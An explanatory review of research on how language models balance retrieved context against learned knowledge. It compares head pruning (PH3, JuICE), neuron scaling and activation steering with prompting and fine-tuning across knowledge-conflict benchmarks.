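# Controlling how much a language model relies on its context: interventions on internal components compared with fine-tuning

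## What does it mean for a language model to rely on its context, and how is it measured?

A language model is a program that continues text. When it answers a question, it can draw on two sources. One is the context, the text supplied along with the question, such as a passage that a search system has retrieved. The other is what the model learned in training and stores in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, or memory. Because memory has gaps and goes out of date, many systems fetch documents and add them to the prompt, a design called retrieval-augmented generation.

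A model's context can disagree with its parametric knowledge. For example, a model that learned that Paris is the capital of France may be asked for the capital when its context contains the sentence "The capital of France is London". *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) formalised cases where the two give different answers as knowledge conflicts. Context reliance is how often a model gives the context's answer in such cases. Disagreement between two retrieved passages is a separate problem. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) found it in the Google results for about 25% of unambiguous questions. A general preference for the context doesn't determine which answer the model gives there, because both answers come from the context.

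Most experiments on controlling the balance between context and memory used open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 1 to 32 billion parameters (individual weights). In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models of up to 32 billion parameters and found that larger ones tended to answer from memory more often. The rank correlation was 0.53 over six kinds of fact, and model families differed widely. Results at this scale may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

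### When a user wants London and when Paris

When a fact has changed since a model was trained, the model should rely on the context over what it learned in training. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the men's football world title, which Argentina held from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that match will name Argentina as champion, but a user who puts the result in the prompt wants the model to answer Spain.

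The London sentence, by contrast, might be a slip, a hoax or text that an attacker planted, and a user who asks about the real France wants Paris. The same user can want a model to follow a document for one task and draw on outside knowledge for another. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a reader who asks a model to summarise a newspaper opinion piece and then to criticise it. The summary should stay with the article, but the criticism needs outside knowledge because an opinion piece can present misleading claims as settled fact.

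When the context is irrelevant to the question, a model should keep its learned answer. This ability is called robustness to irrelevant context, and models can lack it. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave Llama2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, questions it had consistently answered from memory, each with a single irrelevant passage. The model now gave an irrelevant answer 92.4% of the time and its learned answer 6.3% of the time. An early 2023 version of ChatGPT mostly chose "uncertain" instead (72%). Greater reliance on context is therefore a goal for some uses of a model but a defect in others.

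### What there is to change inside a model

The models in these experiments are transformers, which split the prompt into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, each with attention heads and a feed-forward block. The attention heads move information between positions in the text. For example, at the end of the France question, one head can bring in information from the position of "London" in the context. The feed-forward block processes each position separately. Earlier work that Fouilhé and colleagues cite traced part of factual recall to the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers.

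Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds to it. If *h* is the vector at the last position as it enters a layer, the vector that leaves is

*h* + *a* + *f*,

where *a* is the combined output of the attention heads and *f* the output of the feed-forward block. This running sum is the residual stream, and both candidate answers can be present in it at once. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into output probabilities that sum to one: perhaps 0.6 for "London", 0.3 for "Paris" and the rest spread over everything else. It emits a token on the basis of these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again.

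Researchers can apply that last conversion after each layer to see how strongly the model favors London or Paris at that depth. Fouilhé and colleagues did this for conflicts about capitals, using 500 prompts per condition. In every model family, the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network. The technique shows where the preference becomes readable, which may not be where the model computes it.

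Weights and activations differ in how long they last. Training fixes the weights, and they stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the intermediate values (head outputs, feed-forward outputs, the residual stream) that the model computes afresh each time it runs. The methods for controlling context reliance fall into three families according to which of these quantities they alter:

- **Component interventions** change activations. While the model runs, they act on chosen attention heads, neurons or points in the residual stream and leave the weights as they are. Setting a head's output to zero is head pruning. Adding a vector to the residual stream, or setting its value along one direction, is activation steering.
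- **Contrastive decoding** changes only the output probabilities. It runs the France question with and without the London sentence, compares the two sets of probabilities and chooses words from the comparison.
- **Context-faithful fine-tuning** changes the weights, through further training on examples in which the right response is the context's answer. The effect then applies to every later prompt. Instruction tuning also changes the weights, but it is general training on pairs of instructions and responses, with no particular aim regarding context.

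Rewording the prompt is the obvious cheap alternative, and it leaves the weights and the computation itself as they were.

### How researchers build a conflict

To measure context reliance one needs many cases like London and Paris, and the way of making them affects the result a great deal.

Entity substitution is the most popular method, according to *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024). Longpre and colleagues took questions whose answer is a named person, place, organisation, date or number, and used a program to replace every mention of the answer in the passage containing it. In one altered passage on the First World War, for example, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany. The method takes little effort and keeps everything except the answer constant, so an experimenter can vary one property at a time, such as the popularity of the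 substitute or whether it is the same type of entity as the original answer. When the researchers graded samples by hand, they judged 84% of same-type substitutions fluent, compared with 98% of the original passages.

The bigger problem with substitution is that the surrounding words still point to the original answer. Xie and colleagues show a passage in which London has replaced Washington as the capital of the USA, but the mention of the Washington Monument remains. A model that ignores "London" there may be relying on what it learned in training, or it may be reacting to a text that makes no sense, and the test can't be used to distinguish the two.

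They instead had ChatGPT write a counterfactual context, a passage that contradicts what the model learned, from scratch. They first asked each model the question without any context and recorded its answer and supporting background. They then substituted a different answer and told ChatGPT to invent evidence for it. One such passage gives a false account of how Néma, a town in Mauritania, became the seat of the French government. A separate program checked that the evidence supported the new answer, and the researchers dropped every question on which the model's own answer was inconsistent. When given two such passages and none supporting its learned answer, Llama2-7B gave the learned answer in only 2.6% of the cases where it chose between the two answers, and GPT-4 did so in 8.9%. The same models gave their learned answers far more often under entity substitution, so the form of the passage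 explains much of the behavior that earlier work had attributed to a fixed tendency of the model.

Results from fluent passages are hard to interpret because the passages add length, repetition and argument at once. Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a bare false sentence about a capital with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens, and the probability of the context's answer rose on all 31 models, by a median of 0.19. But on Pythia-2.8B, a small research model, inserting 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the share of context answers from 29% to 93%. In other model families, such filler often lowered that share. A high score on fluent passages therefore does not prove that the model responded to the evidence in them.

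MemoTrap is a set of 936 items that Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu submitted to a prize competition. The items contain no passage, and usually no fact is in dispute. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the report on that competition, gives a typical item in which the prompt asks for a quotation ending in "heavy" and then supplies "Absence makes the heart grow". The memorised proverb ends in "fonder", but the instruction requires "heavy". The task measures whether an instruction in the prompt can override a memorised string of words. This is related to the France case but narrower, since someone can know a proverb by heart without believing anything about the world. One technical objection to the scoring is that a model that begins with "fonder" might be starting a longer ending that does finish with "heavy". In the 2023 results, which are now out of date, larger models mostly did worse on the task than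 smaller ones, and GPT-4 scored below chance.

All of these conflicts are artificial, and in most of them the context is wrong. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) instead collected questions that a model got wrong from memory and supplied a real document with the right answer. For example, a model answers that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, but the correct answer, given in the document, is cholera. Across six datasets, three open models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1 to 6.2% of cases. Longpre and colleagues had reported up to 75% with substitution, though on an older and different kind of model. The real-document test is closer to ordinary use, but it includes only facts that the model got wrong, and those answers may be easier to override than a well-known fact such as the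 capital of France. It also assumes that the search system always finds a document containing the answer.

Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) dropped that last assumption in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their dataset, DRUID, contains 5,490 pairs, which match 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites with evidence taken mostly from web searches. Human annotators marked whether each piece of evidence supports or refutes its claim, and half of the evidence was insufficient or took no clear side. Conflicts were also rarer than in synthetic data. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of the supporting evidence contradicted the model's own verdict, against 97% in CounterFact, a widely used set of false statements made from templates. They then measured how far the evidence moved the model's output probabilities towards the verdict it favoured. Supporting evidence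 moved them less in DRUID than in the synthetic sets. Refuting evidence often pushed the model further away from that verdict in the synthetic sets, but this hardly happened in DRUID. However, fact-checking with three permitted verdicts is only one kind of task, and messy evidence makes it hard to say which feature of a passage caused a given answer.

### Counting the answers

Whatever the source of the conflicts, each response falls into one of three groups. It matches the context (London), it matches memory (Paris), or it does neither (Lyon, or a refusal). The share in the first group is the context reliance. Longpre and colleagues also report a memorization ratio,

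*M* = memory answers / (memory answers + context answers),

which leaves the third group out.

Counting how often a model answers from context or from memory only makes sense if it had an answer in memory to begin with, so careful experimenters first ask the question without context. Fouilhé and colleagues tested several small models that could not name a single book's author correctly without context. These models also almost never answered from memory when the context named a different author, which could be mistaken for strong context reliance. The form of the question also affects the result. Changing it, for instance to a sentence that begins "Of course, the capital of France is", moved the share of memory answers by up to 80 percentage points according to their abstract, and by up to 95 according to their results section, so a ten-point gain on one template is weak evidence that a method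 works.

Longpre and colleagues required an exact match, which can also inflate the third group by counting reworded answers as "neither". When they inspected 40 "neither" answers to same-type substitutions, a fifth were the original or the substitute in other words, and nearly half were invented answers found in neither source.

To illustrate how the measures behave, suppose we ask a model ten questions like the one about France, whose learned answers were all correct at the time of training. We ask each question once with a passage that reports a genuine change of capital and once with an irrelevant passage that happens to name another city. We test both cases with and without a method that strengthens the context's influence.

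| | From the context | From memory | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting context, method off | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Conflicting context, method on | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Irrelevant context, method off | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Irrelevant context, method on | 5 | 5 | 0 |

With the method on, context reliance rises from 50% to 80%, and the memorization ratio falls from 4/9 to 1/9. But with irrelevant passages, the model names the stray city five times instead of once. A test that used only conflicts would show the clear improvement and miss this harm. Across both kinds of passage, the user gets the wanted answer 14 times out of 20 with the method off and 13 times out of 20 with it on. The method gains three answers in ten on updates and loses four in ten on irrelevant passages, so it improves results overall only when more than 4/7 of the passages, about 57%, are real updates.

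The memorization ratio can be misleading even on questions where the context conflicts with the model's memory. A cruder method that produced four context answers, no memory answers and six nonsensical answers would get a ratio of zero, the best possible score, while giving fewer context answers than the unmodified model.

Some later measures prevent a model from scoring well by always following the context or always ignoring it. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives credit for the memory answer when the context is irrelevant. Minder and colleagues' pair accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model answers London when told to follow the context and Paris when told to ignore it.

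## What happens when the attention heads that carry one source are switched off?

In the France example, one attention head might carry "London" from the context to the last position while another adds "Paris" from memory. If so, weakening one of them should change the answer without further training. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) tested this in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, using questions about world capitals and mainly Pythia-1.4B, a research model with 384 heads. They converted each head's contribution to the residual stream into token scores and subtracted the score for "London" from the score for "Paris". Memory heads promote the stored answer, so their difference is consistently positive, while context heads promote the answer in the context and have a negative difference.

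Yu and colleagues used 200 prompts to choose one memory head and one context head, then multiplied the chosen head's output by a constant. The best result came from multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7, which reverses its contribution instead of just removing it. Over 62,992 prompts, this raised context answers from 26% to 86.2% and cut memory answers from 43% to 4%. Pushing the model towards memory was much harder, and the best setting produced only about 50% memory answers. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough, because feed-forward blocks also play a part in factual recall.

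The memory head also turned out to be narrow, as a decomposition of its weights showed that the words it promoted most strongly were largely geographical. Applying the same constant to the same head on CounterFact, whose statements cover many kinds of fact, made both context answers and memory answers rarer, and more of the output matched neither. A head that controls answers about capitals may therefore do little to control answers about companies or people.

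### Finding the heads by path patching

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, developed this idea into a method called PH3 (Pruning Head via PatH PatcHing), which sets a whole group of heads to zero. They first traced how the answer reaches the last position in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. To do this, they blocked that position's attention to one part of the prompt at a time, over a band of nine layers, and measured how the answer's probability changed.

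The last position first takes in what the question asks for ("capital of"), then the subject ("France"), and finally the candidate answers, in the middle and late layers. When GPT-2 XL answered from memory, blocking attention to the false city in the context made the learned answer more likely, while blocking attention to the country's name in the context made it less likely. The model thus gets the false answer from the position of the stated city and the learned answer largely from the position of the country.

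However, where the model gets its answer can depend on the prompt. When the context contained both a true and a false sentence about the capital, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time, but in this case it copied the answer from the true sentence.

To choose which heads to prune, Jin and colleagues needed a score for each head. Gradients are a quick way to estimate one, but they mix a head's influence with that of the others. Path patching changes one head at a time. For the aim of making the model follow its context, it works like this on the France prompt:

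1. Run the model on a conflict prompt that it answers from the context, and record the output of every head.
2. Replace "London" in the prompt with a placeholder for an unknown word, run the model again and record every head's output a second time.
3. Run the original prompt once more. Hold all heads at their outputs from step 1 except one, and give that head its output from step 2.
4. Measure how much the model's preference for "London" over "Paris" has changed.
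5. Repeat this for every head, average over many prompts and rank the heads.
6. Set the output of the lowest-ranked heads to zero whenever the model runs.

The importance score of head *h* for the context's answer is

*S*(*h*) = E[(*P*(*c*) − *P*(*m*)) − (*P*′(*c*) − *P*′(*m*))],

where *c* is the context's answer and *m* the memory answer. *P* stands for the probabilities in the normal run and *P*′ for those in the run with the swapped head, and E is the average over prompts. Suppose the normal run gives "London" 0.6 and "Paris" 0.3, a difference of 0.3. If swapping one head changes these to 0.4 and 0.5, the difference becomes −0.1 and the head scores 0.4, so it was helping the context's answer. If swapping another head changes them to 0.7 and 0.2, that head scores −0.2. It was holding "London" back, and PH3 would prune it.

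The score measures how a head responds to the word "London". A head that recalls "Paris" from "France" would produce much the same output in both recordings, because "France" appears in both, so it would score near zero. PH3 therefore removes the heads whose response to the context's answer works against that answer, whatever else they do, so it is a little loose to say that it "switches off the memory heads".

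To do the opposite, Jin and colleagues replace both mentions of "France" with the placeholder and swap *c* and *m* in the formula. They then prune the heads that score lowest for the memory answer. In both cases, they chose how many heads to prune by testing shares from 1% to 15% on 200 development examples. Pruning 5% usually worked well, which is about 51 of the 1,024 heads in LLaMA2-7B.

### What pruning did in eight models

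The experiments covered eight open models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, among them GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA2-13B. Jin and colleagues scored the heads on World Capital alone, and kept only questions the model could answer correctly from memory. They then tested the models, with the same heads pruned, on three other relations: the official language of a place, the country a city is in and the continent a country is in. A fifth dataset, World Capital D, has the same subject, but GPT-3.5 rewrote each false sentence as a document.

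On World Capital, pruning heads to favor memory raised the average share of memory answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Pruning heads to favor the context raised context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. These headline figures come from the same relation the researchers used to score the heads, so they don't measure transfer to other relations.

Instructing the models to answer from the context and ignore their memory produced about 85% context answers on average, a few points short of PH3. Instructing them to ignore the context and answer from memory lowered the share of memory answers in all eight models, to about 21% on average. Most of these models had no training in following instructions, so the words "the given context" may have led them to rely on it more. Combining PH3 with the instruction to use the context raised context answers to about 98%.

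The comparison between PH3 and competing methods is clearest in the results for LLaMA2-7B. One of those methods, context-aware decoding, is a form of contrastive decoding that strengthens the context's influence.

| LLaMA2-7B | Context answers (%): unmodified | Prompt | Context-aware decoding | PH3 | Memory answers (%): unmodified | Prompt | PH3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Capital | 53.7 | 96.6 | 95.5 | 97.4 | 46.3 | 36.0 | 98.1 |
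| World Capital D | 4.0 | 2.2 | 70.6 | 73.4 | 95.5 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Official Language | 80.3 | 73.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 18.8 | 40.0 | 73.7 |
| Country | 46.8 | 41.5 | 86.1 | 94.7 | 52.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 |
| Continent | 69.1 | 80.3 | 98.2 | 99.4 | 30.9 | 77.4 | 90.5 |

When the goal is to make the model rely more on the context, PH3 and context-aware decoding score within three points of each other on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, Country, PH3 leads by almost nine points. The prompt does about as well on World Capital but scores only 2.2% on the document version of that dataset.

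PH3's advantage is clearer when the goal is to make the model answer from memory. It beats the prompt on all five datasets, by 62 points on World Capital and 34 on Official Language, but by only 2 on World Capital D, where the unmodified model already answered from memory. There is no result for context-aware decoding here because, as Jin and colleagues note, it can't directly strengthen memory.

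The results on LLaMA2-7B somewhat overstate PH3's advantage. Averaged over all eight models, PH3 leads context-aware decoding on capitals, by 89% to 78% with the bare sentence and by 69% to 60% with the document. Context-aware decoding does better on the three relations not used to choose the heads, by 89% to 87% on Official Language, 89% to 88% on Country and 86% to 79% on Continent. These gaps are mostly small, but PH3 is better at steering models towards the context only on capitals, the relation the researchers used to locate the heads.

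Transfer towards memory is also uneven. Pruning added 44 points on Official Language, the same as on World Capital, but only 27 on Continent and 17 on Country.

Pruning failed in some cases that don't show up in the averages. Removing heads can suppress one answer without making the other available. In OPT-1.3B, pruning to favor the context cut context answers on Continent from 80.8% to 44.1%. Memory answers also fell, to 1.6%, and more than half of the output matched neither source. In LLaMA2-13B, pruning to favor memory on Continent halved the share of context answers but raised memory answers only from 5.6% to 11.9%.

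A more realistic test used 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, with five retrieved passages per question, at least one of them relevant. Jin and colleagues report an average improvement of 6.2% in recall, a measure of whether the response contains the correct answer, across three models (GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and OPT-2.7B). That figure matches their results for PH3 combined with the prompt. PH3 alone raised recall by 4.8 percentage points and the prompt alone by about 2.4, while context-aware decoding lowered it slightly. All three models did better with 3% of heads removed than with 5%.

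Jin and colleagues did not compare PH3 with fine-tuning, so their results can't show which controls a model better. They also did not study how pruning affects the model's other abilities, and they warn that the pruned heads may have other functions, such as tracking relations across a long text.

The choice of heads matters, even when dozens of late heads are removed. On World Capital, LLaMA2-7B gave 97.4% context answers when PH3 selected the heads by path patching, and 63.2% when they were selected by gradient scores. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly in newer models, suppressing only five context heads in each of three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The share of context answers fell by 83 percentage points in Gemma-3-4B, 41 in Qwen-2.5-3B and 31 in Llama-3.2-3B. Suppressing five randomly chosen late heads instead left the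 share almost unchanged.

Switching off the five memory heads had a weaker effect in these models, raising context answers by 4 to 25 points. In Pythia-1.4B, by contrast, a memory head gave the most control. Which kind of head has the stronger effect seems to depend on the model and on how the researchers select the heads.

### The objection that one head can carry both answers

PH3 treats each head as having a fixed role. But Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, argue that the most influential heads carry both sources at once, and that the balance depends on the prompt. They asked Gemma-2B each question about a capital with no context, with a single false sentence, and with a persuasive paragraph that repeated the false capital several times.

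The first experiment removed whole attention and feed-forward blocks, one at a time. Removing almost any block made the true answer less likely when the model had no context, and more likely when it had the persuasive paragraph. Only six attention blocks and one feed-forward block had a helpful effect in all three conditions.

Removing a single head can also have opposite effects depending on how the context is written. Li and colleagues tested the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context's answer after a bare false sentence. The increases ranged from 0.11 to 0.18, so these heads would usually be classed as memory heads. When the context was a fluent paragraph instead, removing two of the four lowered the probability of the context's answer, by 0.17 for one head and 0.13 for the other, and raised that of the memory answer. A method that selects heads using bare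 sentences would prune these two to make the model rely more on the context, but with a fluent paragraph, pruning them would make it rely on the context less.

Removing more heads can also weaken the effect. Li and colleagues ranked heads by how much removing each one raised the probability of the memory answer when the model saw the paragraph. Removing the best head raised that probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Each head depends on what earlier layers have written to the residual stream, so once an earlier head is removed, a later one may no longer do what it did when it was scored.

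Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that changing a single head may not reliably steer a model towards either source. The evidence on individual heads comes from one small model and one relation, so we can't tell from it how common such reversals are. But it is consistent with PH3's uneven results, and it is a reason to choose heads by testing them on more than one kind of conflict.

### Running the model twice

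Li and colleagues' own method, JuICE ("Just Run Twice"), addresses both problems. To select heads in the first stage, the researchers scale each head's output up or down by several factors and record how the probability of the desired answer changes. They do this separately for each kind of prompt and discard any head with a negative total on any kind. From the remaining heads they keep the best 5 in small models and the best 10 in larger ones, in two groups, one to strengthen and one to weaken. Four examples were enough for this stage, although choosing the strength of the intervention still required a validation set.

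The second stage runs the model twice on the same prompt. The first run is normal, and JuICE saves the outputs of the selected heads. In the second run it changes each selected head's output from *h* to

*h* + *β* *h*₁,

where *h*₁ is the saved output from the first run and *β* is a positive number for heads to strengthen and a negative one for heads to weaken. If nothing earlier in the model had changed, *h* would equal *h*₁ and a *β* of −1 would amount to pruning. But the other interventions do change what a later head receives. JuICE therefore adds or subtracts what the head produced in the undisturbed run, the same condition in which the researchers had scored it.

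A toy model illustrates why this can matter. It has two layers with one head each. The first head marks the word that the context offers as an answer. The second attends both to that word and to the subject of a learned fact, and can write out either answer. The model gives the learned answer when

exp(*C*₂) *C*₄ > exp(*C*₁) *C*₃.

*C*₁ and *C*₂ set how strongly the second head attends to the context's word and to the subject of the fact, while *C*₃ and *C*₄ set how strongly it writes out the corresponding answers. Suppose the context's side is much larger. Both heads then look like context heads when scored one at a time. But once the first head is removed, the second can no longer find the marked word and outputs the learned answer instead. Pruning both heads therefore removes the learned answer along with the context's answer. JuICE instead subtracts the second head's original output,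 which was mostly "London", so "Paris" remains.

Li and colleagues also prove that ordinary training can produce such a mixed head, under strong simplifying assumptions that include a first layer already in place. Their toy model leaves out the hundreds of heads and the feed-forward blocks that real models have.

The experiments used six open base models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters. For steering towards memory, Li and colleagues tested six relations, including capitals and company founders, but chose the heads using only capitals. The comparison included a prompt, PH3 with its usual 200 development examples, PH3 with only 4 examples, and a version of JuICE that runs once and scales each head's current output.

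When the context was only a false sentence, PH3 with 200 examples sometimes did about as well as JuICE. On LLaMA2-7B it gave the correct learned answer 82.0% of the time, against 82.5% for JuICE. The gap was wider with persuasive paragraphs, where the unmodified models almost never gave the learned answer. Averaged over the six models, PH3 raised the share of learned answers to 40%, the single-run version of JuICE to 59% and full JuICE to 70%. More of JuICE's lead over PH3 on these paragraphs therefore came from how it selects and scales heads than from the second run.

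PH3's transfer was also limited on the paragraphs. With heads chosen on capitals, PH3 got LLaMA2-7B to give the learned answer 84.0% of the time on official languages but only 12.1% on company headquarters. JuICE reached 94.4% and 73.6% respectively. On Gemma-2B, PH3's pruning for memory lowered average recall accuracy without any context from 78.1% to 61.2%, while accuracy with JuICE was 79.1%.

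When Li and colleagues varied the prompt templates, JuICE's average score on bare false sentences fell from 84.2% to 70.8% in LLaMA3-8B and from 75.3% to 64.5% in Gemma-2B. The method still had a large effect, since the unmodified models scored below 3% on the varied templates.

In Jin and colleagues' document test, LLaMA2-7B answered from memory 95.5% of the time on rewritten documents about capitals, compared with 0% on Li and colleagues' paragraphs about capitals. A language model had written both sets of passages. Success on "longer passages" in one of these papers therefore doesn't imply success in the other.

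The evidence that JuICE can make models rely more on the context is weaker than its average scores suggest. Li and colleagues tested it on NQ-Swap, which uses the entity substitutions of Longpre and colleagues, and on the four tasks of MemoTrap. JuICE had the highest average on all six models. But four of the five datasets test instructions that conflict with a familiar phrase, and the researchers used one of these, the proverb-ending task, to choose the heads. Some of the largest gains are on that same task, where LLaMA3-8B, for example, scored 75.4% with JuICE and 33.1% with context-aware decoding.

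NQ-Swap is the only one of the five datasets in which a passage contradicts a fact, and context-aware decoding did best on it for three of the six models. On StableLM2-1.6B, context-aware decoding reached 37.0% and JuICE 13.0%, from a baseline of 10.4%. On LLaMA3-8B the two were almost level, at 34.7% and 35.3%. Li and colleagues, like Jin and colleagues, did not include a fine-tuned model in the comparison. JuICE also has to repeat the model's computation and store outputs, so Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is poorly suited to uses where efficiency matters most.

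### Strengthening neurons instead of heads

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *IRCAN*, took a similar approach to the feed-forward blocks, looking for individual neurons that respond to the context. They moved each neuron's activation in 20 steps from its value without the context to its value with it, and summed the effect on the probability of the context's answer. They then picked the neurons that ranked highly on the most examples and multiplied their weights by a constant. Unlike head pruning, this changes the weights, but it involves no training.

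On MemoTrap's proverbs, the method raised LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy from 24.5% to 56.1%. Context-aware decoding alone reached 44.6%, and the two together reached 61.8%. Gemma-2B's accuracy barely changed, from 23.2% to 24.7%. Results on multiple-choice questions also varied. On one set, strengthening the neurons raised LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 57.4% to 57.9%, while context-aware decoding alone raised it to 69.6%.

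## Can changing a direction in the activations control the choice?

Pruning removes chosen attention heads, while activation steering changes the residual stream, the vectors to which all heads add their output. Steering assumes that a behavior such as answering from the context corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. Moving the residual stream along that direction should then change the behavior and leave most others unchanged.

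To find a direction, researchers usually run the model on pairs of prompts that lead to opposite behaviors and record the vector at the last position in some layer. If *x*ᵢ⁺ is the vector for the prompt in pair *i* that favors the context, and *x*ᵢ⁻ the vector for its partner, the steering vector over *n* pairs is

*v* = (1/*n*) Σ (*x*ᵢ⁺ − *x*ᵢ⁻).

Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to a single question. When the model answers a new question, one can add the vector to the state *h* at that layer:

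*h*′ = *h* + *m* *v*.

The multiplier *m* sets the strength, and a negative *m* pushes towards memory. The alternative is to set the state's value along the direction to a chosen number *c*. If *u* is *v* scaled to length one, the current value is the dot product *u*·*h*, and the new state is

*h*′ = *h* + (*c* − *u*·*h*) *u*.

Suppose the residual stream had two dimensions instead of several thousand. The average state is (6, 2) in runs that answer "London" and (2, 5) in runs that answer "Paris". The difference is *v* = (4, −3), which has length 5, so the unit vector in that direction is *u* = (0.8, −0.6). A new prompt produces the state (3, 4), whose value along *u* is 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0. Adding *v* once moves the state to (7, 1), where the value is 5, and setting the value to 5 has the same effect. But if another prompt already produces (7, 1), adding *v* overshoots to (11, −2), where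 the value is 10, while setting the value to 5 leaves the state unchanged.

### A switch between following and ignoring the context

Minder and colleagues looked for a direction of this kind. They gave the model pairs of prompts that were identical except for an instruction to either ignore the context or listen only to it when answering a question. Any difference between the runs therefore comes from the instruction. A second format replaces the instruction sentence with "Context weight: 0" or "Context weight: 1".

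They score a model by pair accuracy. For *N* questions with context answers *c*ᵢ and memory answers *m*ᵢ,

PairAcc = (1/*N*) Σ [answer is *c*ᵢ when told to follow] × [answer is *m*ᵢ when told to ignore],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement holds and 0 if it doesn't. A model that is right on 80% of the prompts of each type gets between 60% and 80%, depending on how far its errors fall on the same questions.

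The main dataset has counterfactual paragraphs that a language model wrote about 23 kinds of fact, such as capitals and the makers of products. Minder and colleagues used 2,048 of its examples to fine-tune the attention components of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tried putting ten worked examples in the prompt without changing the weights. On new questions from the same dataset, pair accuracy was about 90% with fine-tuning and about 88% with the worked examples. Across the Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2 families, fine-tuned instruct models (those already trained to follow instructions) reached 85–95%.

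Two further datasets tested whether the skill carries over. One needs an extra step of reasoning. The context says that London is the capital of France and that Tunis is in the same country as London, and the question asks which country Tunis is in. The fine-tuned Llama model lost a little accuracy on this dataset, and the version with worked examples lost a lot. The other dataset is arithmetic. For example, the context states that 5 = 9 and the question asks for (5 + 1)/2, so the memory answer is 3 and the context answer is 5. Both Llama versions did much worse on arithmetic, though they stayed well above the unadapted model. Mistral transferred less well than Llama to both datasets, while Gemma lost almost no accuracy on the dataset with the extra step.

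The format of the instruction used in fine-tuning also mattered. A Llama model fine-tuned with the numerical weights also followed the written instructions, but one fine-tuned with the written instructions was poor at following the numerical weights.

To find where the model registers the instruction, Minder and colleagues copied attention outputs at the last position from a run with one instruction into a run with the other. Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers can be combined into over four billion sets, so they built the set to copy step by step. Starting from the bottom layer, they extended a block of layers until the source run's answer became readable at some depth, then trimmed the block from the bottom. If a later layer suppressed that answer again, they added that layer to the set.

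Copying layers 12 to 16 was enough to change the answer from "London" to "Paris" and back, but the context's answer didn't become readable until after layer 24. Minder and colleagues infer that the middle layers record which source to use and that later layers fetch the matching answer.

They also tested the feed-forward blocks, which earlier work had linked to stored facts. Using two prompts that differed only in whether the question was about France or Italy, they copied the outputs of every feed-forward block at the last position from one prompt to the other. This raised the learned answer to the copied prompt's question to an average probability of at most 54%, while copying attention outputs in just seven layers raised it to 86%. This is probably because feed-forward blocks look up the fact at earlier positions and attention then carries it to the last position.

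In the last step, Minder and colleagues looked for a single direction, *u*, in layer 16. Here they froze the model and trained only *u*, rather than using the average difference. They took the value along *u* from the run with one instruction, inserted it into the run with the opposite instruction, and adjusted *u* until the model gave the first run's answer. They then deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the value by hand, using 6 to make the model answer from the context and −6 to make it answer from memory.

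A fine-tuned Llama model that scored 95% with the written instruction scored 83% this way. The same direction worked in related models that had never trained on the task:

- The ordinary instruct model scored 73% without any examples, far above what it managed with the written instruction.
- The base model, which has no training in following instructions, scored 0% without examples. With ten worked examples in the prompt it did better than the steered fine-tuned model, and better than the same base model with instructions instead of steering.
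- The base model did not respond well to steering once it had itself been fine-tuned on the task. Minder and colleagues suspect that its weights had moved furthest from those of the model in which they found the direction.

On the reasoning and arithmetic datasets, steering matched or beat the written instruction in the fine-tuned instruct model, the ordinary instruct model and the base model with examples. Steering and fine-tuning both worked better when the context stated the final answer than when the model had to use the context to compute it. Mistral and Gemma each had a usable direction, but the settings differed between models. Mistral needed 5 to answer from memory and −5 to answer from the context, while Gemma needed −100 and 150.

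### Did the switch exist before fine-tuning?

These results are not a clean comparison of steering and fine-tuning, because training helped to find the intervention. Minder and colleagues first trained a model to separate the two instructions, then trained a direction on the cases it got right. Applying that direction to the ordinary instruct model changes no weights but still benefits from the earlier training. The paper does not include the natural comparison, a direction trained in the ordinary model from the start. On the original task, the fine-tuned model with its written instruction still scored 12 points higher than the steered version.

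Minder and colleagues conclude that the instruct model already had the capability, and that the right value along the direction activates it. The 73% is good evidence for part of this, because the ordinary model's later layers were unchanged and so must already respond to the direction. The base model's 0% is weaker evidence against this conclusion than it seems, because the same weights did well once the prompt contained examples. This suggests that the base model had trouble with the form of the task rather than with choosing a source.

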